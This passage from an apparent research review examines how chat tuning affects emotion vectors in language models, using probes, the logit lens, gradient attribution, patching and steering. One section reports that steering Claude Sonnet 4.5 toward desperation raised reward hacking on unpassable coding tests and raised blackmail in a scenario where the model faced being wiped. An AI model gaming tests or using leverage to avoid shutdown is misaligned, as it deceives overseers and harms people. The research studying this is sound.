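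The centered results deserve little weight in either direction. Deviations from an average cancel out when one averages them, so the centered profile would be zero for every emotion if the cosine did not first scale each dialogue's deviation to the same length:

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} \frac{h_i - \mu}{\lVert h_i - \mu\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activity on dialogue $i$ and $\mu$ is the average over all 500. Each centered reading is the projection of this one leftover vector onto an emotion vector. In the 9B model, the leftover vector has a length of about .02, down from .94 before centering, so a couple of unusual dimensions can easily dominate it. The results are therefore poor evidence that tuning rearranged the model's emotional responses (−.121) or preserved them (.954).

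The shifts in the uncentered readings also vary by model size. The 2B and 9B models' shifts correlate at .54, but the 27B model's shifts correlate with theirs at only .23 and .17. In the 27B model, tuning mainly lowered guilt-related and wistful emotions, like "remorseful" and "nostalgic". The emotions it raised most included "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent", which would suit an emotionally flat assistant, but also "nervous" and "anxious".

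Hollowell used this pattern to predict that tuning would also lower five readings on twelve new scenarios. All five fell, but the combined result for the three main readings, all related to guilt, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056).

The shifts correlate only weakly with the changes that Sofroniew and colleagues published for Claude (−.24, .23 and .03, from the smallest model to the largest). "Reflective" is among Claude's largest increases and among the 27B model's largest decreases. "Spiteful" fell more than any other emotion in Claude but rose in Gemma 2B. The two developers' post-training may have had different effects, but the studies also used different prompts and token positions, so the cause of the mismatch is unclear. Either way, Claude's shift toward brooding and gloom does not look like a general result of chat tuning.

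Hollowell's dialogues also contain little emotion, so they test only whether tuning changed the background level of each emotion on ordinary text. A tuned model could have unchanged background levels and still respond half as strongly to a message about a death in the family.

### What a fixed probe assumes

Both comparisons rely on the assumption that an emotion vector means the same thing before and after post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues state this assumption, and one of their experiments supports it. They had the models choose between pairs of the 64 activities and turned the choices into ratings, then added emotion vectors to the tokens describing some of the activities. In the post-trained model, "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at .85 with how well its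 ordinary activation tracked the model's preferences. The correlation was .87 with the same vectors in the base model, so they have a similar effect there.

A correlation ignores the overall size of the effects, so this result doesn't show that the vectors are equally powerful in both models. The base model also had weaker preferences, so the researchers calculated its ratings differently. The experiment measured choices between two options, so it provides little evidence about the path to emotional words.

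A probe's direction can shift during post-training even when the model still represents the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. In the Olmo family, the base model's probe direction had a cosine of only .72 with the post-trained ones at 7B parameters, and .83 at 32B. Directions from different stages of post-training were nearly identical. Emotion vectors may be more stable than this, but the .72 figure helps estimate how large the error could be.

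Suppose a sadness feature has an activation of 4 in the base model, and a researcher measures it with a vector from the tuned model. If that vector has a cosine of .72 with the base model's own, the reading is 4 × .72 ≈ 2.9. A tuned model with a true activation of 2.9 would get the same reading, so the researcher would miss a drop of more than a quarter. With a vector from the base model, a tuned model whose activation was still 4 would instead seem to fire less.

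Steering has the same problem. Adding one unit of the tuned vector to the base model adds only 0.72 units of the base model's own feature. If that feature has a path strength of 0.5, its measured strength in the base model will be 0.36, assuming the rest of the added vector has no effect on the word. If tuning had lowered the true path strength to 0.36, the two models would look the same and the gating would go undetected.

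Retraining the probe for each model avoids a mismatch in direction, but a new probe's accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a representation activates. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model's score on a recall task fell from .59 to .51 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a refitted probe showed no trend, so the information was still readable even though the model used it less successfully.

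A fixed probe may be especially difficult to use at the colon before the reply. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models represent who wrote a text, probes trained on base models worked almost as well on the post-trained versions when applied to the text itself. At the position where the answer forms, post-training had reorganized the information, and in four of six model families even newly trained probes did worse there on at least one set of texts. The emotion results fit this pattern, with almost no change across Hollowell's dialogues and a moderate change at the colon in Claude's prompts. But the models and prompts differ too much for this to be strong evidence.

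Where researchers probe the model also affects whether a change looks like lower activation or gating. Suppose a user writes about their dog's death, and a sadness feature reaches 8 on the user's words in both the base and tuned models. In the base model, attention (the mechanism that carries information between tokens) passes half of this on to the colon, giving 4. In the tuned model, it passes on an eighth, giving 1. A researcher who measures only at the colon will conclude that the feature fires less in the tuned model, while one who starts from the user's words will see equal activation and a weaker path to the reply, which is gating. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest thinking of the changes in activation as mostly changes in how the network connects concepts.

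The opposite error is also possible, because a rise in activation can hide gating. If tuning doubles a feature's activation from 4 to 8 and halves its path strength from 0.5 to 0.25, the word gains 2.0 logits, the same as before, even though the probe reading is higher. The higher "sad" and "heartbroken" readings in Claude therefore don't rule out a weaker path from those emotions to the words.

### Distress in Gemma and Gemini

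To study tuned models that express far too much emotion, Soligo and colleagues gave chat models impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations had reached high frustration, compared with under 1% for any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini Flash also criticized itself but stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes became incoherent, writing in capital letters and producing rows of sad faces.

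Their comparison with base models covers only the text, so it doesn't show whether tuned Qwen and OLMo have less frustration internally or just express less of it. They could not compare Gemini with its base model because that model is not public.

Gemma can become frustrated even when its earlier replies are calm. In *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah rewrote all of Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone and then kept rejecting its answers. High frustration returned within five to seven turns. Shah then trained the model to give the calm answers it would have given without the rejections, and the share of highly frustrated replies at turn 20 fell to zero. But Shah measured only behavior, so the training could have made the frustration representation less active or weakened its path to emotional words.

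Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's distress with preference optimization, after training it only to imitate calm answers had failed. To compare the original and retrained models internally, they ran both on the same frustrated conversations and projected the residual stream onto about 1,200 emotion words. They measured how many standard deviations each word's logit was above or below its usual level on ordinary chats, and scored each emotion by averaging over its words.

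In one long conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, and sadness later became dominant. In the retrained model, neither score rose above 0.2. Across twelve conversations, the peak for negative emotions was about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one. Both models processed the same text, so calmer writing alone can't explain the drop.

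Which layers needed retraining also suggests that more than the wording changed. Retraining only the last 20 layers was not enough, while retraining layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as retraining the whole network. Soligo and colleagues take this as evidence that the retraining reduced the internal emotion. However, the middle layers could also contain a mechanism that limits how much emotion representations affect the wording.

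In a test of recovery from distress, the last 200 tokens were cut from extremely frustrated replies, and the retrained model continued from there. It was still highly frustrated in 38% of continuations, about as often as the base model and less often than the original Gemma. If the training had blocked the route to distressed words, these continuations should have been calm. The training seems instead to have made the model less likely to enter the distressed state, although a model can also continue an upset passage just by matching its style.

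The internal score can't settle this because it measures how strongly the model's activity favors emotional words. In the earlier notation, it is closer to $a \cdot G$ than to $a$. It would fall if the frustration feature became less active, if the feature turned away from the directions the unembedding uses, or if another signal suppressed those words. Measuring activity along a frustration vector extracted separately from each model, on the same conversations, would help distinguish these cases. The experiment also compares two chat-tuned models, so even a clear drop in activation would show what 280 preference pairs did to Gemma, not what Google's original post-training did to the base model.

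## Reading emotion vectors through the output vocabulary

If training has turned an emotion feature away from the directions that the unembedding reads, the feature can fire as strongly as before and still have less effect on the model's output words. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, is the simplest test because it needs only the emotion vector and the model's final weights. Hollowell applied it to the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 and found that emotion vectors point to emotion words about as clearly after tuning as before.

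### From a vector to a ranked list of words

To apply the lens, a researcher takes the dot product of the emotion vector with each token's column of the unembedding, then sorts the vocabulary by score. The top tokens show what kinds of words the vector promotes. The researcher can also look up the rank of the emotion's own word, such as "sad" for the sadness vector. This rank is easier to compare across layers and models than the full list.

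In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "sad" vector most strongly promotes "mour" (the start of "mourn"), "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying". The tokens it lowers most include "excited" and the exclamation mark, and those the "calm" vector lowers most include "desperate" and several swear words. These vectors could therefore change the tone of a reply that never names an emotion.

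In its simplest form, the lens gives word $w$ the score

$$s_w = u_w \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the emotion vector and $u_w$ is the word's column. This is the direct part of path strength, without the final normalization. A second version of the lens includes that step. For Gemma 2 the formula is

$$s_w = u_w \cdot \left(\frac{g \odot v}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(v^2) + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

Here $g$ holds a separate gain for each dimension of the residual stream, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is the same for every token, so it can't affect the ranking. Any difference between the two rankings comes from the gains, which reach about 82 in base Gemma 2 27B.

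The plain version shows which tokens' unembedding columns the vector points toward. The normalized version shows which tokens the model would favor if the vector were the entire residual stream at the last step. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* tests both on base Gemma 2 27B. With normalization, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for "guilty", and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with unrelated word fragments. The paper's explanation is that an emotion vector, as a difference between averages, lacks the large background activity of a real residual stream, so the normalization's gains amplify directions unrelated to emotion.

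The plain version does give cleaner lists, but the model applies the gains to everything in its residual stream, including the emotion vector. Suppose a small amount of $v$ enters the final residual stream $h$. Per unit of $v$, the word's logit $\ell_w$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_w \approx \frac{u_w \cdot (g \odot v)}{r} - \frac{h \cdot v}{h \cdot h}\,\ell_w$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square size of the entries of $h$. The first term includes the gains, so the messier list may be closer to what the vector does when it reaches the end of the network unchanged. The second term scales all the existing logits up or down together. The effect also depends on $r$. If training doubled the size of the residual stream, the same vector would move every logit half as far, and both versions of the lens would still give the same rankings as before.

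The choice of version also complicates comparisons between papers. TransformerLens, a software library many researchers use for this work, folds the gains into the unembedding by default, so two people could both multiply a vector by "the unembedding" and get different lists. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report whether they applied the normalization.

### Gemma's word lists before and after tuning

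Hollowell used the plain version to compare all six Gemma 2 models on twelve emotions, again at the two-thirds layer. An emotion counted as on-theme if at least two of its top five tokens were emotion-related. A new Claude session graded the token lists in random order, using a rubric Hollowell had fixed before producing the lists.

| Model size | On-theme in base | On-theme in tuned | Lost after tuning | Gained after tuning |
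|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 | guilty, afraid, nervous | none |
| 9B | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | angry | inspired |
| 27B | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | loving | calm, guilty |

Across the three model sizes, 29 of 36 lists were on-theme before tuning and 27 were after. Five lists stopped being on-theme and three became on-theme, a difference that could easily be chance. No emotion's list stopped being on-theme at more than one size. Only the 2B model had a sizable drop, and part of that drop depends on a single token. For "guilty", the base version has both "blames" and "blamed" in its top five tokens, while the tuned version has only "blamed".

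The grading is also crude. Base 9B's top tokens for "guilty" include the German "deswegen" and "deshalb" and the Czech "kvůli", which mean roughly "therefore" or "because of". They fit the idea of being to blame, but they don't name an emotion, so the list scored zero. "Calm" failed in five of the six models because its top tokens were pleasant in a general way. But "inspired" passed in base 27B even though "neglected" and "dusty" were among its top five tokens. This test would probably detect a general collapse of the link between emotion vectors and emotion words, but it could easily miss a moderate weakening.

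### The depth at which emotion words become readable

Hollowell also used the normalized version to find the rank of each emotion's own word at every layer, for the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so chance would give a median rank near 128,000. Hollowell counts the words as readable once their median rank is within the top 10,000.

| Median rank of the emotion's own word | 27B base | 27B tuned |
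|---|---|---|
| After the first layer (layer 0) | 127,700 | 128,600 |
| Layer 21 | about 25,500 | about 26,000 |
| Layer 23 | about 6,300 | about 3,700 |
| First layer within the top 1,000 | 29 | 29 |
| First layer within the top 100 | 34 | 34 |

In both 27B models, the emotional words are unreadable for the first half of the network, then jump into the top 10,000 at layer 23. They rank somewhat higher in the tuned model at that point, whereas a weakened direct path would lower their rank. In the 2B and 9B models, both base and tuned, the words' median rank is between 3,700 and 5,100 after the first layer and stays within the top 7,750 after that. Random directions rank near chance in models of all three sizes, so the early readability in the smaller models comes from the emotion vectors themselves.

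The last layer tells us the most about the path to words, because only the normalization and the unembedding come after it. A vector from that layer also contains whatever earlier layers wrote in response to the emotional text, so it captures some of the indirect path. When Hollowell split the words by valence, the median rank at the last layer in all six models was between 18 and 42 for positive words and between 13 and 25 for negative words. If tuning had turned the emotion vectors well away from their words, the tuned models should have had much worse ranks.

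Negative words are ahead of positive ones even in the tuned models, although one might expect an assistant's training to weaken the link between negative emotions and their names in particular. With word frequency controlled, negative words remain ahead in all six models, but the difference is statistically significant in only three (both 9B models and base 27B).

These ranks can't rule out a uniform weakening of the vectors' effect on the logits. Suppose a sadness vector directly adds 0.2 logits to "heartbroken" for each unit of activation. If tuning halved the vector's effect on every token, the word would gain only 0.1 logits but keep the same rank. Hollowell reports ranks and on-theme verdicts but not logit sizes, so there is good evidence that the vectors still point toward the right words, but only weak evidence about how much they raise those words' logits. A better test would compare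 the logits in base and tuned models, after allowing for any change in the size of the residual stream.

Hollowell calls the run of unreadable layers in the 27B models a "gate". This differs from "gating" used to mean a fall in path strength. The base model also has this gate, so post-training did not create it.

It may not even be a feature of the model's computation. The unembedding expects the last layer's format, and an earlier layer may store the same information in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens* to address this problem. For each layer, they trained a map that converts the residual stream into the last layer's format, choosing the map that best reproduces the model's final predictions. ("Tuned" here refers to training the lens and has nothing to do with chat tuning.)

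Hollowell suggests repeating the measurement with a tuned lens. If the emotion words then appear well before layer 23, the gate depends on the choice of lens. Distance from the last layer can't be the full explanation, because the 9B model has nearly as many layers as the 27B model (42 versus 46), and its emotion words are readable from the start. But the models differ in training as well as size. Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions.

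A tuned lens would be less useful for isolating the direct path. Its maps learn to predict the final output, so they can approximate some of the computation that later layers normally do. If the tuned lens's reading changed after post-training, the change could come from the direct path, the indirect path or the maps themselves.

### The same readout in Llama

The direct path to emotion words also exists in a tuned model from another developer. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' extraction method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same emotions and number of stories. For 57 of the 171 vectors, the emotion's own word was among the top 20 tokens, which would almost never happen with a random direction. Hong also compared scores across the whole vocabulary for five pairs of opposite emotions, including happy and sad. In all five pairs, the two vectors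 pushed the scores in opposite directions overall.

An earlier version of Hong's analysis found only 9 matches instead of 57 because it searched for words like "excited" without the space that normally comes before them, and the tokenizer treats the two forms as different tokens. If a comparison between base and tuned models made this kind of mistake for only one of them, the error could look like a large effect of training. Hong did not test the base version of Llama, so the result can't show whether the path was stronger before chat tuning.

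### Features that promote emotion words

An emotion vector is an average over many stories, so it may combine several things that the model represents separately. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for more specific features in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Each model's autoencoder has 131,072 features and takes its input from a layer about halfway through the model.

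For each emotion, Presa and de Oliveira used the logit lens to score every feature against a list of words for that emotion. A language model then rated how well the top tokens of the highest-scoring features fit the emotion. They steered the model with the most promising features while it wrote short scenes, and a panel of five language models judged which emotion each scene expressed. They found at least one working feature for each of the twelve emotions in their first set, in both models. Most results were based on only two to seven texts each.

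Presa and de Oliveira call these features "naming-gates", although they promote an emotion's words rather than block them. One in Llama, for example, promotes "embarrassment", "shame" and "humiliation".

However, only seven of Llama's twelve features clearly work by promoting the emotion's own words. The awe feature promotes "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", the horror feature promotes suffixes like "-lessly", and the sadness feature's top tokens are nearly meaningless. Steering with these three features still produced awe in 3 of 3 texts, horror in 7 of 7 and sadness in 5 of 5. Another feature's top tokens were all about comedy, but steering with it mostly produced embarrassment.

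Later layers can evidently turn a feature into emotional text even when its direct effect on emotion words is weak, so a poor logit lens reading is weak evidence that the whole path has failed. A good reading also doesn't guarantee that the feature will produce the expected emotion.

Presa and de Oliveira at first wrongly concluded that post-training had blocked confusion in Llama, because steering with their candidate feature never produced a text that the judges called confused. They had chosen that feature because it was especially active on scenes about confusion. The logit lens showed that it promotes "street", "city" and "sidewalk", and steering with it produced scenes of people lost in a city. They then searched through all the features and found one that promotes "clarify", "misconception" and "confusion". Steering with it produced confusion in 3 of 3 texts.

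The second steering result needs some caution because the judges tended to call incoherent text confused, including 6 of 7 texts produced with a randomly chosen feature. Presa and de Oliveira also used the new feature at a strength of 14, the highest for any of Llama's twelve emotions. At that strength, the judges called all 3 texts produced with even the aesthetic appreciation feature confused. The list of promoted words is better evidence that tuned Llama still has a path to words for confusion. In any case, the first failure came from choosing the wrong feature, and the same error could make other emotions look suppressed.

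An emotion may also have no single feature. Presa and de Oliveira could not produce joy in Llama with any one emotion feature, but when they combined the excitement feature with one for a reverent, grateful first-person voice, all 15 judgments were joy. In Gemma, a single feature was enough. Researchers who test features one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that tuned Llama has lost its path to joy.

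They tested only tuned models, so it is hard to say what tuning changed. But the sparse autoencoder for Llama was trained on the base model's activity, which means that directions learned before post-training still lead to emotional text afterward. That would be unlikely if tuning had completely rerouted the path. The base model might still need a smaller push to produce the same effect, which their experiments don't test.

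They also found a feature in each model that shifts prose from naming emotions toward showing them through physical details. With this feature added, Gemma described a couple breaking up over dinner without emotion words, mentioning an untouched plate of pasta instead. Even without this feature, steered Llama used emotion words 1.89 times as often per token as steered Gemma across the texts for 15 further emotions, while Gemma relied more on imagery. The rank of an emotion's own word doesn't capture emotion expressed through imagery. A chat assistant with a similar preference for indirect wording could use fewer emotion words even if each unit of the emotion feature raised their logits as much as it did before chat tuning.

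### Plain stories and assistant replies

Hollowell's vectors come from plain stories. A tuned model might represent emotion in different directions when it answers a user, much as Jeong's vectors differed between reading and writing. A vector taken from stories could then point to all the right words but have little to do with the tone of a reply.

For a given vector, though, chat formatting can barely change the direct path. The model uses the same unembedding and gains at every token, whether it is continuing a story or answering a user, so the vector's direct effect can change only if the rest of the residual stream changes the normalization. If a tuned model writes "heartbroken" freely in fiction but avoids it as an assistant, the cause is probably something the lens doesn't show, and finding it requires running the rest of the network.

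## Measuring how much emotion features influence the output

An emotion vector can align closely with the output direction for a word like "heartbroken" and still have little effect on that word's probability, because dozens of later layers can amplify, redirect or cancel the vector before the model picks a token. To measure the effect through these layers, researchers either calculate how the output depends on the feature or change the feature and observe the output. These experiments show that emotion features in chat-tuned models strongly affect tone and behavior. But no published study seems to have measured whether these features raise the probability of emotional words less in chat-tuned models than in their base models.

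### Attribution from a single run

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into shares. The researcher runs the model once on a prompt and records what each component (an attention head or a feed-forward block) adds to the residual stream at the last token. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$, its share of word $w$'s logit is

$$D_c = \frac{u_w \cdot (g \odot o_c)}{r}$$

As in the logit lens, $u_w$ is the word's unembedding column, $g$ holds the normalization gains and $r$ is the size of the final residual stream, fixed at its value in that run. The shares of all the components and the token embedding add up to the word's logit. To get an emotion feature's share, the researcher replaces $o_c$ with $a \cdot v$, the feature's activation times its vector.

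This method misses the effects a component has through other components. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) point out that an attention head may contribute little to the answer directly but be critical because it determines what a later head reads. Similarly, a sadness feature that works by making a later head attend to the user's mention of their loss would have a direct share near zero.

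Gradient-based attribution includes these indirect routes. After the forward run, the researcher does a backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, to find how the word's logit would respond to a small change in each number in the residual stream. The first-order estimate of the feature's effect is

$$\Delta \ell_w \approx a\,(v \cdot \nabla_h \ell_w)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer and token, $v$ has length 1, and the gradient $\nabla_h \ell_w$ is the list of those responses. The part in brackets is the path strength $G$ for this prompt, so the estimate is $a \cdot G$ again. This estimate approximates how far the word's logit would fall if the researcher removed the feature. One backward pass covers every layer and token, so scanning a whole network takes little compute.

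### Where the first-order estimate fails

The formula assumes that the slope at the current activation stays the same down to zero. That fails if the effect saturates. For example, a later component might respond to a sadness activation of $a$ by raising the logit of "heartbroken" by $2\tanh(a/2)$, which levels off at 2. An activation of 1 then adds 0.92 logits and an activation of 4 adds 1.93. The slope at 4 is only 0.07, so the formula gives 4 × 0.07 ≈ 0.28 logits, about a seventh of the true effect.

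Saturation can easily look like gating. If both models have the same curve, but the feature's activation is 1 in the base model and 4 in the tuned one, the slopes are 0.79 and 0.07. Someone comparing gradients would conclude that the path had weakened by more than 90%, even though the feature adds twice as much to the logits in the tuned model. This could happen in practice, since sadness readings rose in Claude after post-training.

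One remedy is to average the slope over the whole range, a method known as integrated gradients:

$$\ell_w(h) - \ell_w(h - av) = a\int_0^1 v \cdot \nabla \ell_w(h - t\,a v)\,dt$$

Integrating the gradient as the feature is gradually removed gives the exact effect of removing it, but the researcher has to approximate the integral with several backward passes. Some of these passes use partly edited residual streams that the model might never produce on its own.

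Saurez and colleagues list normalization as another known problem for gradient methods. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so a feature's effect depends on its share of the residual stream. If the feature points the same way as the stream, the rescaling cancels almost all of a small change along it, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the feature would change the output a lot.

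Large pushes cause a different problem, because they shrink the rest of the stream after rescaling. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream makes the stream only 0.5% longer. Adding one as long as the stream makes it 41% longer, and rescaling then shrinks the original contents to 71% of their former size. The logits of words unrelated to the emotion can then fall simply because the vector takes up so much of the stream. With even larger pushes, the curve flattens because the stream contains little besides the vector.

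### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test how they affect the output. For example, a researcher could run the model on a message about a dog's death and a similar one about a dog's haircut, then copy the residual stream at one layer and token from the first run into the second. The later layers continue from the altered state. The researcher then measures the change in some output, such as the logit of "heartbroken" minus the logit of "glad", often as a fraction of the difference between the two runs before patching.

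Patching doesn't depend on a linear approximation, because the network runs with the change in place. But it is slow, since each component needs its own forward pass. It also copies everything at that position, including the topic, unless the researcher transfers only the part along the emotion vector. If two components carry the same information, replacing one may change very little, so both can look unimportant.

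Keeman used patching to test whether models rely on the emotion information that probes detect. Keeman copied the activity at the colon before the answer, where a random guess among the eight emotions would be right 12.5% of the time. Some patches were between texts of the same type, either ones that contain emotion words or the vignettes that avoid them. Others went from a text with emotion words into a vignette. These are the success rates at the best layer for each condition:

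| Model | Within texts with emotion words | Within vignettes | Into a vignette, same emotion | Into a vignette, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 75.0% | 44.6% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 87.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 87.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

Keeman argues from the last column that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then labels the vignette correctly by itself. But the paper defines success as a shift toward the *source* emotion. By that definition, patching rage into a grief vignette succeeds when the answer moves toward rage, which would mean the patch carries the specific emotion. Keeman's explanation works only if success means giving the vignette's own label. The samples are also small, with 8 same-emotion pairs and 17 different-emotion pairs.

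On either reading, the activity at that colon affects the answer. But the table doesn't compare base and tuned versions of the same model, so it can't show what tuning changed. Base Gemma has the highest rate on vignettes, but it is also the largest of the three models and comes from a different family than the other two.

### Steering curves

To get a steering curve, a researcher adds an emotion vector at several strengths, both positive and negative, and records the output at each. The slope near zero estimates path strength, and the rest of the curve shows where the effect saturates or the model breaks down.

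*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) measured such curves in Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. Adding an emotion vector to the image tokens at a strength of 0.5 raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 5.34 on one set of face photographs and 4.96 on another. The other five emotions became less likely on average. Random vectors of the same size were also tested as a control, because any large disturbance might change the answer.

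Log-probabilities can be misleading when comparing two models. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its log-probability by 1.94 if the word starts with a 1% chance, but by only 0.57 if it starts with a 50% chance. A base and a tuned model with the same path strength could therefore have very different log-probability curves. The difference in logits between an emotional word and a neutral one doesn't have this problem.

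Scoring whole replies makes the curve even harder to interpret. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggression toward calm and scored the text with an emotion classifier. Between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the probability of anger fell from .945 to .041. The logits may have changed more gradually, because the model always chose the most likely token, so a slight change in the logits could switch one early word and thereby alter the rest of the text.

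*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found that emotional intensity rose more smoothly in the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, increasing steadily with steering strength. The replies also moved further from their original meaning, so some of the added emotion may come from a change of subject.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to measuring path strength because it reports the average effect of sparse autoencoder features on logits for each emotion. But the task is recognizing emotions in text, so the results are limited evidence of how readily a model expresses them.

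### Emotion circuits in Llama and Qwen

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced emotional expression to individual neurons and attention heads. They mainly studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They did not test a base model.

They began with 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. A system prompt told the model to reply in one of six emotions, such as anger or surprise. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input, subtracted the average over the six versions of each scenario, and averaged the results to get a vector for each emotion at each layer.

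To find the neurons behind a vector, Wang and colleagues used a form of direct attribution, with the emotion vector as the target instead of a word. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. Its contribution is its activity $g_j$ times the dot product of that direction, $d_j$, with the emotion vector:

$$c_j = g_j\,(d_j \cdot v)$$

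Attention heads don't allow such a simple calculation, so the researchers switched them off one at a time and measured how much the residual stream's projection onto the emotion vector fell.

Switching off just the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer of Llama sharply reduced this projection, and switching off many more had little further effect. In Qwen, switching off the top two per layer lowered the score by 71 to 200 points, depending on the emotion, while switching off two random neurons lowered it by 0.3. These large effects are partly to be expected, because the researchers chose the neurons for their contribution to the same projection they then measured.

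The evidence for specific attention heads is weaker, at least in Qwen. Wang and colleagues say that random interventions made almost no difference, but switching off one random head per layer lowered the score by 129 points, more than switching off the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. With eight heads per layer, switching off the selected heads had a larger effect, lowering the score by 434 to 562 points, compared with 323 for random heads.

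They also measured how strongly each attention or feed-forward step influences the representation of the emotion near the end of the network. They added a small push along the emotion vector at one step, measured how far the final state moved along a reference emotion direction, and divided by the size of the push. Like path strength, this is a slope, but it measures the effect on an emotion direction inside the model instead of on a word. They used it to decide how many neurons and heads to select from each layer, and called the selected set an emotion circuit.

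The most convincing result came when the researchers removed the emotion instruction and boosted the circuit's neurons and heads by the amount the instruction would normally have added. Another model judged that 99.65% of Llama's replies expressed the intended emotion. Adding the emotion vectors to the residual stream had worked 91% of the time overall, but only 68% of the time for surprise. Saurez and colleagues also found that intervening on selected heads can work better than an instruction, producing the target emotion in 69.8% of cases compared with 53.1%.

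Chat-tuned Llama therefore has a very effective route from these components to an emotional tone. Qwen's results are less even:

| Emotion | Instruction | Adding the emotion vector | Boosting the circuit at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| Surprise | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Anger | 96% | 1% | 18% |
| Sadness | 87% | 5% | 57% |
| Fear | 94% | 0% | 41% |
| Disgust | 88% | 4% | 100% |

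Adding the vector worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training made Qwen resist negative emotions. If they are right, this result is the kind of selective gating that the suppression claim predicts.

Safety training may not be why Qwen is hard to steer toward anger. Qwen writes angry replies 96% of the time when told to, so training has not blocked every path to angry words. Boosting the circuit also produced disgust every time, which doesn't fit a general block on negative emotion. The boost may have been too small, since in Dong and colleagues' experiments, too, Qwen2.5 became more emotional only with a doubled vector. The base version of Qwen might be just as hard to steer toward anger, and without testing it we can't tell what safety training contributed.

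Path strength can evidently also vary a lot with the situation. At double strength, the anger circuit produced an angry reply to 39% of the scenarios that ended badly, but to only 8% of those that ended well.

### Cheating without emotional words

An emotion feature can strongly affect what a model does without changing its tone. The clearest example comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' coding experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used seven tasks, including the list-summing problem, each with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or game the tests (reward hacking), for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

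Increasing the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of the residual stream's average size, raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The direction of these effects was fairly consistent across tasks, although reward hacking was much more common on some tasks than others.

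In the list-summing task, steering toward "desperate" at +0.05 left no clear emotional signs in the model's output. The model wrote that the last test was too slow, then raised the possibility of finding a way to "cache results or use a formula". Its final code checked a few entries and treated the rest as following the same pattern. Subtracting "calm" instead produced "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

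The researchers changed only the vector, so it must have caused the extra cheating. It could do this without producing emotional wording because a feature has a separate path strength for every token. "Desperate" might make the tokens that begin a shortcut in the code much more likely, while barely raising the probability of words like "please" or "hopeless". Someone who measured only the emotional words would conclude that the feature had little influence.

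However, the "desperate" vector can still produce emotional words in Claude. In another experiment, the model played an office assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Steering with the vector at the same strength (+0.05) raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and this time the model's reasoning became visibly frantic. Whether desperation shows in the model's words therefore depends on the situation as well as the vector.

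These curves can also fall while the feature still influences the output. Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At high strengths, the model acted so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage, which did not count as blackmail.

None of this shows that post-training separated desperation from its expression. Code and technical comments rarely contain emotional language, whoever writes them. A base model continuing the same programming session might also take shortcuts in a calm tone, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't run the coding experiment on the base model. The finding that the transcript looked calm also comes from reading it, which could miss a small rise in the logits of emotional words.

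### A paired test of path strength

To test gating directly, researchers could steer a base model and its tuned version in the same way and compare how much more likely emotional words become. Both models should be given the same text, ending at a point where an emotional word would be natural. If each model wrote its own reply, the researchers would soon be measuring the effect in different contexts.

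At each steering strength $s$, the researcher would average the logits of a set of emotional tokens $E$ and subtract the average for equally common neutral tokens $N$:

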